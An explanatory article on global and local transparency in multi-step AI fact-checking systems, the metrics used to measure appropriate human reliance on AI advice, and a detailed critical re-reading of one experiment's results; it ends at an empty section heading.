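# Global and local transparency in human-AI workflows, and their effects on reliance on intermediate decisions and retrieved evidence

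## What are global and local transparency in a workflow with several steps?

Global and local transparency are two kinds of information that people can get about an AI system that answers a question in several steps. Global transparency shows the whole process by listing the steps and the system's answer at each one. Local transparency shows the basis for the answer at a single step, mainly the documents used to reach it. Both matter because these systems make mistakes, and people who use them have to decide when to follow their advice.

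He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, ran an experiment in which people checked factual claims with an AI system's help. One claim was that the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is a treaty extending the multilateral trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is a party to it. That is one sentence, but a checker has three things to establish:

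1. GATS is a treaty.
2. Its purpose is to extend the multilateral trading system to the service sector.
3. All WTO members are parties to it.

The AI system was a version of ProgramFC, which Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*. A language model first writes a short program that breaks the claim into sub-facts (task decomposition). For each sub-fact, a search component fetches three Wikipedia documents, using a standard formula that scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it. A second language model reads those documents and labels the sub-fact true or false. The last line of the program combines the labels with AND, OR and NOT. The GATS claim requires all three sub-facts to be true, so its last line uses only AND. The system correctly answered "true".

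The labels are the system's intermediate decisions, and the documents are its retrieved evidence. Pan and colleagues found that splitting up claims with four linked parts raised the accuracy score by 14.9% over having the same model judge each claim in one go when both methods had the right documents, and by 6.7% when the system had to search for them. Splitting claims up still leaves many errors. The version by He and colleagues reached 67.7% accuracy on 1,127 claims that split into three sub-facts.

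Under the AND rule, the system can reach a correct verdict even when some of its steps are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the second model labels each sub-fact correctly 90% of the time and that its errors are independent. If all three sub-facts are true, a single error makes the verdict "false", so the system is right about 73% of the time (0.9³). If exactly one sub-fact is false, the verdict is wrong only when the model labels the false one "true" and the other two correctly, which happens about 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9). The verdict is then right about 92% of the time, but all three labels are right only about 73% of the time. In about 19% of cases, therefore, the verdict is correct but at least one label is wrong, and a user who sees only the verdict cannot tell.

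### What the user sees

Without either kind of transparency, the user of this system sees the word "true". Global transparency adds the three sub-facts with the AI's label beside each. With local transparency, the user can look at sub-fact 3 on its own and read the three documents the search component found for it.

He et al. define global transparency as an overview of the AI system's process, and local transparency as the decision criteria and evidence for a specific sub-task. The boundary is not entirely clear, since they count the label on sub-fact 3 as global even though it concerns a single step. Their definition of local transparency also includes decision criteria, but in practice local transparency comes only from the documents.

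Participants who checked a claim in one go, without the steps, got the same documents on a single page. In this experiment, local transparency adds only the link between a document and the step it is supposed to settle.

### An older pair of meanings

The terms "global" and "local" already had settled meanings in explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' behaviour understandable to people. A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, and a local explanation accounts for one prediction. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives "Why did my loan get rejected?" as a local question. Its global example is the set of equations in an epidemic model, which determine how the system behaves for any transition rates. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) distinguishes the two by whether they cover one instance or the entire data distribution. It says that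 customers and physicians need local explanations because they care about the case in front of them, while scientists and business decision-makers mostly want global ones.

By that standard the list of steps for the GATS claim is local, because it concerns one claim and doesn't show how well the system handles other claims about trade or what sort of wording causes errors. Yet He and colleagues describe what the steps and labels provide as the "overall logic of the AI system", and the survey *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) uses "overall logic of the model" for the older idea. Someone who reads that global transparency changed people's reliance might therefore picture a chart of which inputs weigh most across thousands of cases, but participants in the GATS experiment saw no such chart.

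The two vocabularies overlap in places. The routine of decomposing, retrieving, labelling and combining is the same for every claim, so a description of it is global in both senses. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) also describes an intermediate "modular" level, at which methods explain only parts of a model because the whole is too complex. A user who learned that the search component often misses the relevant page would have this kind of knowledge, because it is general but covers only one part.

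| What the user sees | Term in explainable AI | Term in He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs sway the model across all claims | Global | Outside the definition |
| The fixed routine: decompose, retrieve, label, combine | Global | Global |
| The three GATS sub-facts and the AI's labels | Local | Global |
| The documents for sub-fact 3 | Local | Local |

Research on AI agents, systems that choose and carry out their own sequences of actions, separates these levels more clearly. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) set out to explain a run's trajectory, its whole sequence of states, actions and observations, rather than a single step or a summary of many runs. On two agent benchmarks, they found that inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs. This general pattern doesn't locate the fault in a particular run, so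 they needed that run's log to find it. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) similarly call for moving from explaining models to explaining systems, partly because an early error can spread through every later step. In these terms, the list of GATS sub-facts and labels summarizes one trajectory.

### Trust, reliance and the chance to check

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. He and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by what people did after seeing the AI's advice. Trust and reliance can differ. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may think poorly of a system and still have to rely on it. A person may also trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever assessing its advice.

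Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The AI's "true" on the GATS claim was right, so a user who overrode it would be under-relying. If the system had misread a document about membership and answered "false", a user who accepted that answer would be over-relying. Accuracy alone may not show whether a user is relying appropriately. A user who accepts every answer from a system that is right 70% of the time will score 70% without distinguishing good advice from bad, so researchers use the finer measures described in the next section.

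Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI says only that a maze has a way through, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the user can check it in seconds. If the path runs into a wall, the user knows that it fails, but not whether another path exists. An explanation of how the AI searched for the path would be much less useful, even if it were accurate.

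Fok and Weld support this with a tally of 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's advice and confidence score were enough without any explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, when they could already see the published results, so the tally illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

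For the GATS claim, the theory favours local transparency. A user who knows nothing about trade law cannot check the system's conclusion from three sub-facts marked "true", but could confirm sub-fact 3 by reading a document which states that every WTO member is a party to GATS. However, for two of the ten claims in the experiment, the documents for one step were not enough to decide it, although the AI's label was correct. Local transparency therefore gives users material for a check, but the quality of the check depends on what the search component found.

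### What each kind of transparency might do

An overview might help users find the weak step. Sub-fact 3 is visibly the riskiest part of the GATS claim, since a single WTO member that is not a party would make it false, and a user with limited time could start there. An overview can also expose a bad plan. Pan and colleagues had annotators examine 300 claims that ProgramFC got wrong. When a claim required two linked reasoning steps, 71% of the failures came from errors in executing a sound program. When it required four, 77% came from the program itself, usually from a faulty structure. A careful reader could catch a faulty structure from the list of steps, without seeing any documents. (The planner was Codex, an early OpenAI model, so a newer system may have a different mix of errors.) He and colleagues kept only claims with a correct decomposition, so their experiment could not test this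 benefit.

The opposing expectation is that an overview mainly makes the system look competent, because a tidy list of labelled sub-facts resembles careful work whether or not the labels are right. He and colleagues predicted that showing the steps would increase reliance, citing earlier evidence that people trust a system more when they can see its reasoning. More reliance helps only on the claims that the AI gets right. Explanations may also strengthen the "illusion of explanatory depth", psychologists' term for people's belief that they understand how something works better than they do. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) found more over-reliance when a language model enriched the conversation in which users could explore explanations of an AI's advice. They suggest this illusion as the likely cause, but they inferred it from the pattern of reliance.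 The dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) extends the suspicion to explanations by analogy.

The hope for local transparency is that users will check the individual steps. He and colleagues predicted that people who worked through the steps with the evidence for each, before seeing the AI's advice, would become more critical of it and rely on it more appropriately. They also predicted that the benefit would grow with the accuracy of people's own decisions at the steps. The GATS claim is well suited to this kind of checking because a user can judge each of its sub-facts separately. In other claims, one step depends on the result of an earlier one. An example from Pan and colleagues is the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada. One step finds the director's name, and the next checks that person's birthplace. If the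 system picks the wrong director, the documents for the birthplace may still be clear, and a user who checks only that step will not notice the error.

The opposing concern is that users may be overloaded. With three documents for each of three sub-facts, a user has nine to read per claim. He and colleagues expected a claim to take two to three minutes, which leaves 13 to 20 seconds per document if the user does nothing else. People who checked the claim in one go had the same nine documents, so the step-by-step workflow adds no reading. It divides the documents into three groups and requires a verdict on each sub-fact, which could make the work easier or just add three decisions.

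Three steps is also very few for a current agent. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, observe that the log of an agent's run is often too long and complex for people to inspect, especially people without technical training. They provide both views of a run through a structured report that ties each step to evidence in the log and a short narrative of the whole. The report also flags places where the agent acted as though it had settled a requirement without support in the log. Users could use these flags to decide which step to open first, which would save them some reading.

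## How is appropriate reliance measured for answers, steps and documents?

To tell whether advice changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing it. In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. The design comes from older research on human advisers, in which researchers called the person making the decision the "judge".

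Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain why the participant's first answer, given before seeing the AI's advice, matters. If a participant and the AI both end on "true", the participant may have recognised good advice, or may have thought "true" all along. Errors are ambiguous in the same way, since a doctor who misses a cancer may have dropped a correct diagnosis on the AI's advice, or may have been going to miss it anyway.

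### Measures for the final answer

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for two measures of how much people rely on an AI:

- Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers
- Switch fraction = answers switched to the AI's ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's

Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues introduced two that do, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Some later papers add "positive" to both names.

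- RAIR = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right
- RSR = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong

A low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance.

Suppose a user checks ten true-or-false claims and the AI is right on seven. Of those seven, the user is initially wrong on three and switches to the AI's answer on two of them, so RAIR is 2/3. Of the three claims the AI gets wrong, the user is initially right on two and keeps the right answer on one of them, so RSR is 1/2. On the other five claims, the user and the AI agree from the start, correctly on four and wrongly on one, and the user keeps those answers.

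This user's final answers match the AI's on eight of ten claims. Very different behaviour can produce the same agreement fraction, even when that fraction seems reasonable for an AI that is right on seven. User A in the table is the one just described. Users B, C and D give the same first answers as A but respond differently to the five disagreements.

| User | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
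|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 80% | 60% | 2/3 | 1/2 | 70% |
| B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 60% | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| C | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 80% | 60% | 1/3 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 70% |

User B makes no mistakes in handling the advice, while user C gives up every right answer that the AI disputes, but the two have the same agreement fraction and the same switch fraction. User D accepts all of the AI's advice and is as accurate as user A. Accuracy is still the most common measure in the review by Raees and Papangelis, used in 16 of the 22 studies. Ten studies use RAIR and nine use RSR.

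Thirteen of the studies report over-reliance, which traditionally counts every case where the user's final answer matches a wrong answer from the AI. User A's final answers match two of the AI's three wrong answers, but the AI changed A's mind on only one of them. A had already made the other mistake before seeing any advice, so RSR leaves it out.

RAIR and RSR leave out every case in which the user and the AI initially agreed, which is a drawback when the user can see the AI's steps. Suppose both answer "true" to a false claim, and the list of steps then shows the user that the AI mislabelled a sub-fact. If the user changes to "false", global transparency has helped as its supporters hope, but neither score changes. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases deliberately because they see them as collaboration rather than reliance. In the fact-checking experiment, He and colleagues treated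 frequent switches from agreement to the opposite answer as a sign of unreliable work and removed participants who made three or more.

RAIR and RSR also have to be read together, since an intervention can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they only showed which features of the case mattered. RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The ranges are wide and the comparison groups differ, but the examples seem to have made people more willing to accept both good and bad advice.

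### When the AI is seldom wrong

In the experiment by He and colleagues, the AI gave wrong advice on only three of the ten claims. Each participant's RSR is therefore based on at most three decisions and can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. A participant who was initially right on just one of the three claims can only score 0 or 1. The standard deviations of RSR in the four groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.48, close to the maximum of about 0.5 for a score between 0 and 1, so most participants probably scored 0 or 1.

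Someone whose first answers were wrong on all three claims has no RSR, because the formula divides zero by zero. If people had a 50% chance of getting each claim right at first, one in eight would have no score, and if the chance were 30%, about one in three would have none. Each way of handling these participants has a drawback. Dropping them removes the people who found the misleading claims hardest. Scoring them 0 treats them as over-reliant, and scoring them 1 treats them as having kept a right answer, though they never had one to keep. Pooling everyone's decisions before dividing avoids undefined scores but gives more weight to people with more right first answers.

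The paper's appendix states no rule and refers readers to two earlier papers for RAIR and RSR. He and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers can check how they handled these cases and recompute the scores under a different rule.

Participants could choose "Uncertain" as their first answer, but their final answer had to be "true" or "false". If "Uncertain" counts as a wrong first answer, a participant who then accepts right advice raises RAIR, but one who accepts wrong advice doesn't lower RSR, because their first answer wasn't right. The scores would then miss over-reliance among undecided participants, who may be the most open to it.

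Researchers can get more usable decisions by showing participants more wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their model was 86% accurate, but they selected 16 reviews, half of which it had misclassified. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR went from 72% to 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that would also have lowered RSR significantly. This conclusion is too strong, because the rise in RAIR was itself borderline (p = 0.05) and, with standard errors of about three points, the experiment could easily have missed a modest fall in RSR. Selecting the reviews this way also gave participants far less accurate advice than the model would normally give.

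People's first answers also determine which cases count toward each score, a problem that more data would not fix. Working through a claim step by step may change those answers. If it helps people get the easier claims right before they see any advice, only the harder ones will be left in RAIR, and the score could fall even though people use advice just as well as before. Comparing two groups that did the first stage in the same way is safer.

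### Relying too much or choosing badly

Scoring each decision by whether the advice was right also judges people with hindsight. Someone who follows a 95% accurate AI on a question they know nothing about has acted sensibly, even if the AI turns out to be wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) add in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition can lead to contradictory conclusions. People working with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition calls over-reliance.

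Their alternative defines the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The right level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. A person over-relies by following the AI more often than this and under-relies by following it less often. The framework then compares four scores:

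- R₀ is the score from always using the AI's answers or always using the person's first answers, whichever is better.
- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the actual person did.
- B is the actual person's score.

Two losses follow, both as shares of the possible gain from combining the person and the AI:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)
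- Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

In the ten-claim example, the AI alone scores 70% and the user's first answers score 60%, so R₀ is 70%. An ideal user would follow the AI on the three disagreements where it is right and reject it on the other two, which gives an R of 90%. User A also follows the AI on three of the five disagreements, which is the right number, so A has no reliance loss and the whole 20-point shortfall is discrimination loss. User D follows the AI on all five, which limits the score to 70%, so D's shortfall is entirely reliance loss. A and D have the same accuracy but need different help. D might benefit from learning that the AI is wrong three times in ten, whereas A needs a way to tell which answers are wrong, and evidence for each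 step might provide it.

The 90% figure is based on an ideal user who can always tell which answer is right, but some errors may be impossible to spot in advance. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate. They group similar cases and tell the ideal user only whether the AI or the person tends to do better in each group.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on questions from a law school admission test, participants followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, according to a later reanalysis. This over-reliance lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would probably not have helped much. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little by consulting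 them. Such a study leaves almost no room for people and AI to do better together than the AI alone.

In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If most advice is right, people can raise their appropriate reliance score by following more of it, without getting better at spotting errors.

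Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction at once, and others made their own prediction first. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore make people's reliance look better than it would be with a chatbot, where they often see the AI's answer first.

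### Measures for steps and documents

These measures all concern the final answer. He et al. add two measures of appropriate reliance (AR), AR-Intermediate for steps and AR-Evidence for documents. AR-Intermediate is the share of a user's decisions about sub-facts that are correct. A user who correctly judges 24 of 30 sub-facts, three for each of ten claims, scores 0.8.

AR-Intermediate measures how accurately participants judged the sub-facts on their own, with the documents in front of them. They made these judgments before they saw the AI's labels, so the score doesn't measure reliance on the AI, despite its name. Two people who each get 24 sub-facts right have the same AR-Intermediate, even if one then accepts all the AI's labels and the other ignores them. A link between AR-Intermediate and final accuracy would also be hard to interpret, because anyone who has judged all three sub-facts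 correctly already knows the verdict on the claim.

Researchers could measure reliance on the intermediate decisions by asking for a second judgement of each sub-fact after showing the AI's label, and then calculating RAIR and RSR for the steps. These ten claims would have been too few for that, because the AI mislabelled only four of the 30 sub-facts and a step-level RSR would therefore be based on at most four decisions.

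The score also penalises participants who answered "Uncertain" on the two sub-facts that the documents could not settle. They read the evidence correctly, but the formula gives credit only for matching the true label.

AR-Evidence applies only to the group that had to rate each document. These participants rated whether the document was useless, partially supported the sub-fact, fully supported it or contradicted it. The score is the share of ratings that exactly match those of an expert, who was one of the paper's authors. If the expert chose "full support", a rating of "partial support" scores no better than "contradiction", though it is a much smaller mistake and may be a reasonable difference of opinion.

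A correct rating doesn't show that the document affected the decision, either. A person can rate all three documents correctly and still follow AI advice that contradicts them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) comes closer to measuring reliance on evidence, because it treats following the AI's advice, using its explanations and using the underlying evidence as separate behaviours. People who reported relying more on the system followed its advice more (a correlation of 0.43) and used its explanations more (0.26), but tended to use the evidence less. These correlations can't show whether reading evidence makes people more sceptical or sceptical people read more evidence, but they suggest that a single reliance score would hide the difference between relying on the system's advice and explanations and using the evidence.

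Few studies examine checking directly. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, and they separate trying to check from succeeding. All 18 studies they compare examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two scepticism. They suggest recording what people do, such as whether they consult a source or revise an answer. In a step-by-step fact-checking task, that could mean logging which documents a person opens before changing a verdict, which AR-Evidence does not capture.

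## What happened when an experiment varied the two kinds of transparency?

In the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, some participants saw an overview of the AI's steps, and others worked through those steps with the documents for each. A control group that saw no steps did best, giving the right final answer 71% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw the overview and 66% for people who went step by step. People in a fourth group, who went step by step and also rated every document, were right 62% of the time. Someone who accepted all of the AI's advice would have scored 70%.

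People with the overview gave up right answers more often when the AI disagreed than people who went step by step did. However, the step-by-step group turned down more good advice.

### Four ways to check the same ten claims

He and colleagues recruited 284 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and analysed the responses of the 233 who passed their quality checks. Most were novices, with 83% reporting little or no knowledge of large language models and 71% reporting little or no knowledge of fact-checking.

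In this version of ProgramFC, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 split each claim into sub-facts, the BM25 formula ranked the documents, and flan-t5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters, labelled the sub-facts. He and colleagues drew 40 claims at random, ten for each combination of claim (true or false) and AI verdict (true or false). They kept the 15 that GPT-3.5 had split correctly and chose five true and five false claims from these. The AI's verdict was correct for seven of the ten.

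| Group | Before the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Judge the whole claim from nine documents on one page | The AI's verdict |
| Overview | Same as control | The verdict, the three sub-facts and the AI's label for each |
| Multi-step | See the three sub-facts, then judge each one from its own three documents | Same as overview, plus the participant's own answers on the sub-facts |
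| Document-rating | Same as multi-step, and rate how useful each document is | Same as multi-step |

The main results were as follows (RAIR concerns switching to right advice, and RSR keeping a right answer against wrong advice).

| Measure | Control | Overview | Multi-step | Document-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Final accuracy where the first answer differed from the AI's | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
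| Agreement fraction | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Switch fraction | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| RSR | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

He and colleagues registered three predictions before collecting data, so they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by three and used 0.017. The groups differed significantly on both accuracy measures, agreement and RSR, but not on the switch fraction or RAIR. The RAIR result is weak evidence that the groups were alike. With about 58 people per group, the study could reliably detect a difference in RAIR between two groups only if it was roughly 0.22 or more. The drop from 0.60 in the control group to 0.48 in the multi-step group could therefore be real or due to chance.

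Gaole He included the study in a dissertation in October 2025 with its result tables unchanged. The paper was then under review for the 2026 CSCW conference. *User Interaction Dataset for paper "Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance"* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) reported no new results.

The paper's text lists 62 people in the overview group and 60 in the multi-step group, but the accuracy percentages for individual claims fit only if those group sizes are swapped. For example, 15.0% is 9 of 60 and 14.5% is 9 of 62. The text is most likely wrong, which would not affect the results. If the tables' group labels are wrong instead, the two groups' results would have to be swapped. The released data could show which is wrong.

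### The overview and wrong advice

The first prediction was that the overview would increase reliance on the AI, but the published numbers don't establish that an overview makes people agree with an AI more often. He and colleagues report that it raised agreement significantly and count the prediction as supported, a claim repeated in the dissertation. However, agreement rose only from 0.80 to 0.83, and their list of significant differences between pairs of groups doesn't include this one. Judging by the published means and standard deviations, the rise is about 1.3 standard errors, and significance at the 0.017 threshold requires about 2.4.

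The fall in RSR, from 0.73 to 0.47, is much more convincing. It is about three standard errors if every participant had a score, and this pair is on the list. The comparison is also fair, because both groups did the first stage in the same way.

He and colleagues also report each group's accuracy on each claim. Averaging those figures separately for right and wrong advice gives a clearer picture than the agreement fraction:

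| Average final accuracy | Control | Overview | Multi-step | Document-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven claims with right advice | 86% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| Three claims with wrong advice | 34% | 24% | 34% | 32% |

People with the overview followed wrong advice more often than the control group did, but they didn't follow right advice any more often. The small rise in agreement therefore came entirely from claims where the advice was wrong. This doesn't quite prove that the overview made wrong advice especially persuasive, because the control group already followed right advice 86% of the time, which left less room for that rate to rise.

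Most of the harm also came from a single claim, that the travel company Orient Express changed its name to Belmond. The claim was true, but the AI mislabelled two of its three sub-facts and answered "false". In the control group, 18 of 54 people got it right, compared with 9 of 60 in the overview group, a gap of 18 percentage points. The gaps on the other two misleading claims were 1 and 9 points. Seeing two sub-facts marked "false" may have made the wrong verdict look better supported, but testing that would require more than one claim.

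He and colleagues suggest that the overview gave people an illusion of understanding the system. They had based their prediction on the idea that visible steps raise trust, but none of the four scales on the trust questionnaire differed significantly between groups. The scale for how understandable and predictable the system seemed came close (p = 0.021), but the paper doesn't report which groups scored higher. People who were generally more inclined to trust automation agreed with the AI more often (a correlation of 0.17) and had lower RSR (−0.24), though both relationships were weak.

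### What going step by step fixed

The second prediction was that the multi-step workflow would produce more appropriate reliance than checking a claim in one go. He and colleagues report that it didn't, but they also conclude that the workflow can do better when the AI's advice is misleading. This is true only in comparison with the overview group. On the three misleading claims, the multi-step group and the control group both averaged 34%. Going step by step cancelled the harm done by the overview, and a designer could get the same result by leaving the overview out.

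The recovery from the overview's harm is less certain than the harm itself. RSR was 0.47 in the overview group and 0.65 in the multi-step group. He and colleagues report the difference as significant, but it is only about two standard errors by the same rough calculation.

The averages also conceal three quite different results:

| Misleading claim | AI's advice | Control | Overview | Multi-step | Document-rating |
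|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orient Express and Belmond (true) | "False" | 33% | 15% | 15% | 28% |
| The moth *Teldenia strigosa* (false) | "True" | 9% | 8% | 26% | 25% |
| The Travelling Church emigrants (false) | "True" | 59% | 50% | 63% | 44% |

The moth claim is the best evidence in the experiment for local transparency. Its sub-facts concern who described the species and when, where it lives, and how long its forewings are. These details are easy to miss among nine documents and presumably easier to spot in the three documents for one sub-fact. Of the people who checked the claim in one go, 10 of 114 got it right, compared with 30 of 119 who went step by step, a difference of more than three standard errors. Three quarters of the step-by-step group still accepted the wrong advice.

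The evidence that the workflow helped with misleading advice comes entirely from the moth claim. On the other two claims, the multi-step group averaged 39% accuracy and the control group 46%. On one of these, the Belmond claim, the multi-step group's accuracy was less than half the control group's.

The logic of the claims may explain why the workflow helped with the moth and hurt with Belmond. Each claim is true only if all three of its sub-facts are true, so a person can reject a wrong "true" by finding one false sub-fact but has to be satisfied with all three to reject a wrong "false". Judging the sub-facts separately gives people three chances to find something wrong, which should push them towards "false".

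The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Although half of the claims were true, the multi-step group answered "true" only 47% of the time, compared with 54% in the control group. It was less accurate than the control group on the five true claims (63% against 75%) and slightly more accurate on the five false ones (69% against 66%). A tendency to answer "false" would improve results on the moth claim even if nobody had found the error. But the document-rating group, which answered "true" 55% of the time, did almost as well as the multi-step group on the moth claim without that tendency, so at least some people probably found the error.

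### How mistakes on the steps add up

On the seven claims where the AI was right, the multi-step group's accuracy was 80%, six percentage points below the control group's. He et al. call this under-reliance and suggest that people made mistakes on the steps, saw that the AI disagreed with them, and came to doubt the AI.

Participants in the two step-by-step groups judged 73% of the sub-facts correctly. If their errors were independent, they would get all three sub-facts in a claim right only 39% of the time (0.73³). On a true claim, 61% of people would therefore have at least one answer that conflicted with the AI's correct "true".

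A person would be more likely to judge a false claim correctly than a true one. If exactly one of the three sub-facts is false, the person would wrongly conclude "true" only by missing the false sub-fact and accepting the other two, which happens about 14% of the time (0.27 × 0.73 × 0.73). In the other 86% of cases, the person would conclude "false", sometimes for the wrong reason, and would agree with correct advice.

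The results show the same contrast. When the AI correctly said "true", the multi-step group was 75% accurate and the control group was 86% accurate. When the AI correctly said "false", the two groups were nearly equal, at 86% and 88%. The calculation explains the direction of the effect but not its size, because people could still change their minds after seeing the advice, their errors were probably not independent, and the 73% figure counts an answer of "Uncertain" as a mistake.

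About three fifths of the multi-step group's shortfall when the AI's advice was correct comes from one claim, about Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief who served in the US Navy during the Second World War. The AI correctly judged the claim true, but the documents did not contain enough evidence to settle one of its sub-facts. Accuracy on this claim was 80% in the control group, 63% in the overview group and 50% in the multi-step group. Someone who looked for support, found none and rejected the AI's answer counts as under-relying, even though local transparency encourages people to check the evidence.

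A claim about the BBC journalist Stephanie Flanders had the same gap in its evidence but was false. The multi-step group judged this claim with 84% accuracy, close to the control group's 87%, presumably because doubt about the unsupported sub-fact led people to the right verdict.

Gaps in the evidence would probably matter more in ordinary use than they did in this experiment. On the dataset these claims came from, Pan and colleagues found that ProgramFC's accuracy score was 92 when they supplied the right documents and 68 when the system had to search for its own. Much of the system's error therefore comes from failed searches. In this experiment, He and colleagues note missing evidence only for the Haynes and Flanders claims, where the advice was right. On the three misleading claims, the documents were apparently good enough and flan-t5-xl misread them, so a careful reader could have caught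 the mistake. When the search fails, people who read the documents may notice that something is missing but still be unable to find the answer.

### Confidence and first answers

Participants also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. In both step-by-step groups, confidence fell after people saw the AI's advice and labels. It changed less in the other two groups. He and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that working through the steps made people more critical of the AI. This interpretation is doubtful because the ratings measured people's confidence in their own decisions.

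For the step-by-step groups, the two ratings also measure different things. The first is the average confidence over three sub-facts, and the second is confidence in the whole claim. Someone who is 80% sure of each of three independent sub-facts should be only 51% sure that all three are true. So some fall in confidence would be reasonable even if the AI's advice had no effect.

A similar problem affects RAIR and RSR, which depend on a person's first answer. The control and overview groups gave a first verdict on the whole claim. The paper describes no such verdict for the step-by-step groups, so He and colleagues apparently inferred one from the answers on the sub-facts. If so, a person who got one sub-fact wrong would count as having started with the wrong verdict, even if they would have judged the whole claim correctly. Final accuracy and the agreement fraction avoid this problem because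 every group gave its final answer the same way.

### Rating every document

He and colleagues added the document ratings to make people read more carefully, which they expected to improve decisions on the sub-facts. Each participant in this group rated 90 documents and judged 30 sub-facts and ten claims. The group did worse on the sub-facts than the multi-step group, and had the lowest final accuracy and the lowest agreement with the AI.

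Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire with six scales. The document-rating group reported significantly higher mental demand than each of the other groups, and more frustration than the control group. The groups did not differ significantly on the other four scales. The group using the plain multi-step workflow did not report significantly higher workload than the control group on any scale, so overload is unlikely to explain its lower accuracy.

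For the document-rating group, overload is a more plausible explanation. He and colleagues suggest that tired and less confident participants relied more on the AI, citing the group's low RSR of 0.46. The accuracy figures don't fit well with greater reliance, which should have raised agreement with correct advice. The group followed correct advice only 74% of the time, compared with 86% for the control group, and followed wrong advice about as often (68% against 66%).

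The document-rating group also lost accuracy when the AI correctly answered "false", whereas the multi-step group had not. The document-rating group was right on 73% of these claims, compared with 86% for the multi-step group. General fatigue or carelessness could explain this loss, but a lean towards "false" or extra reliance on the AI could not. Participants in every group received the same £4 base payment plus 5p for each correct decision, so those in the document-rating group had little reason to put in the extra effort.

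The low RSR is still puzzling because the group's final accuracy on misleading claims was nearly the same as the control group's. This could happen if more of its members started with the right answer, or if more first agreed with the wrong advice and then changed their minds. The published averages don't show which happened, but the released data should.

### Do better decisions on the steps improve reliance?

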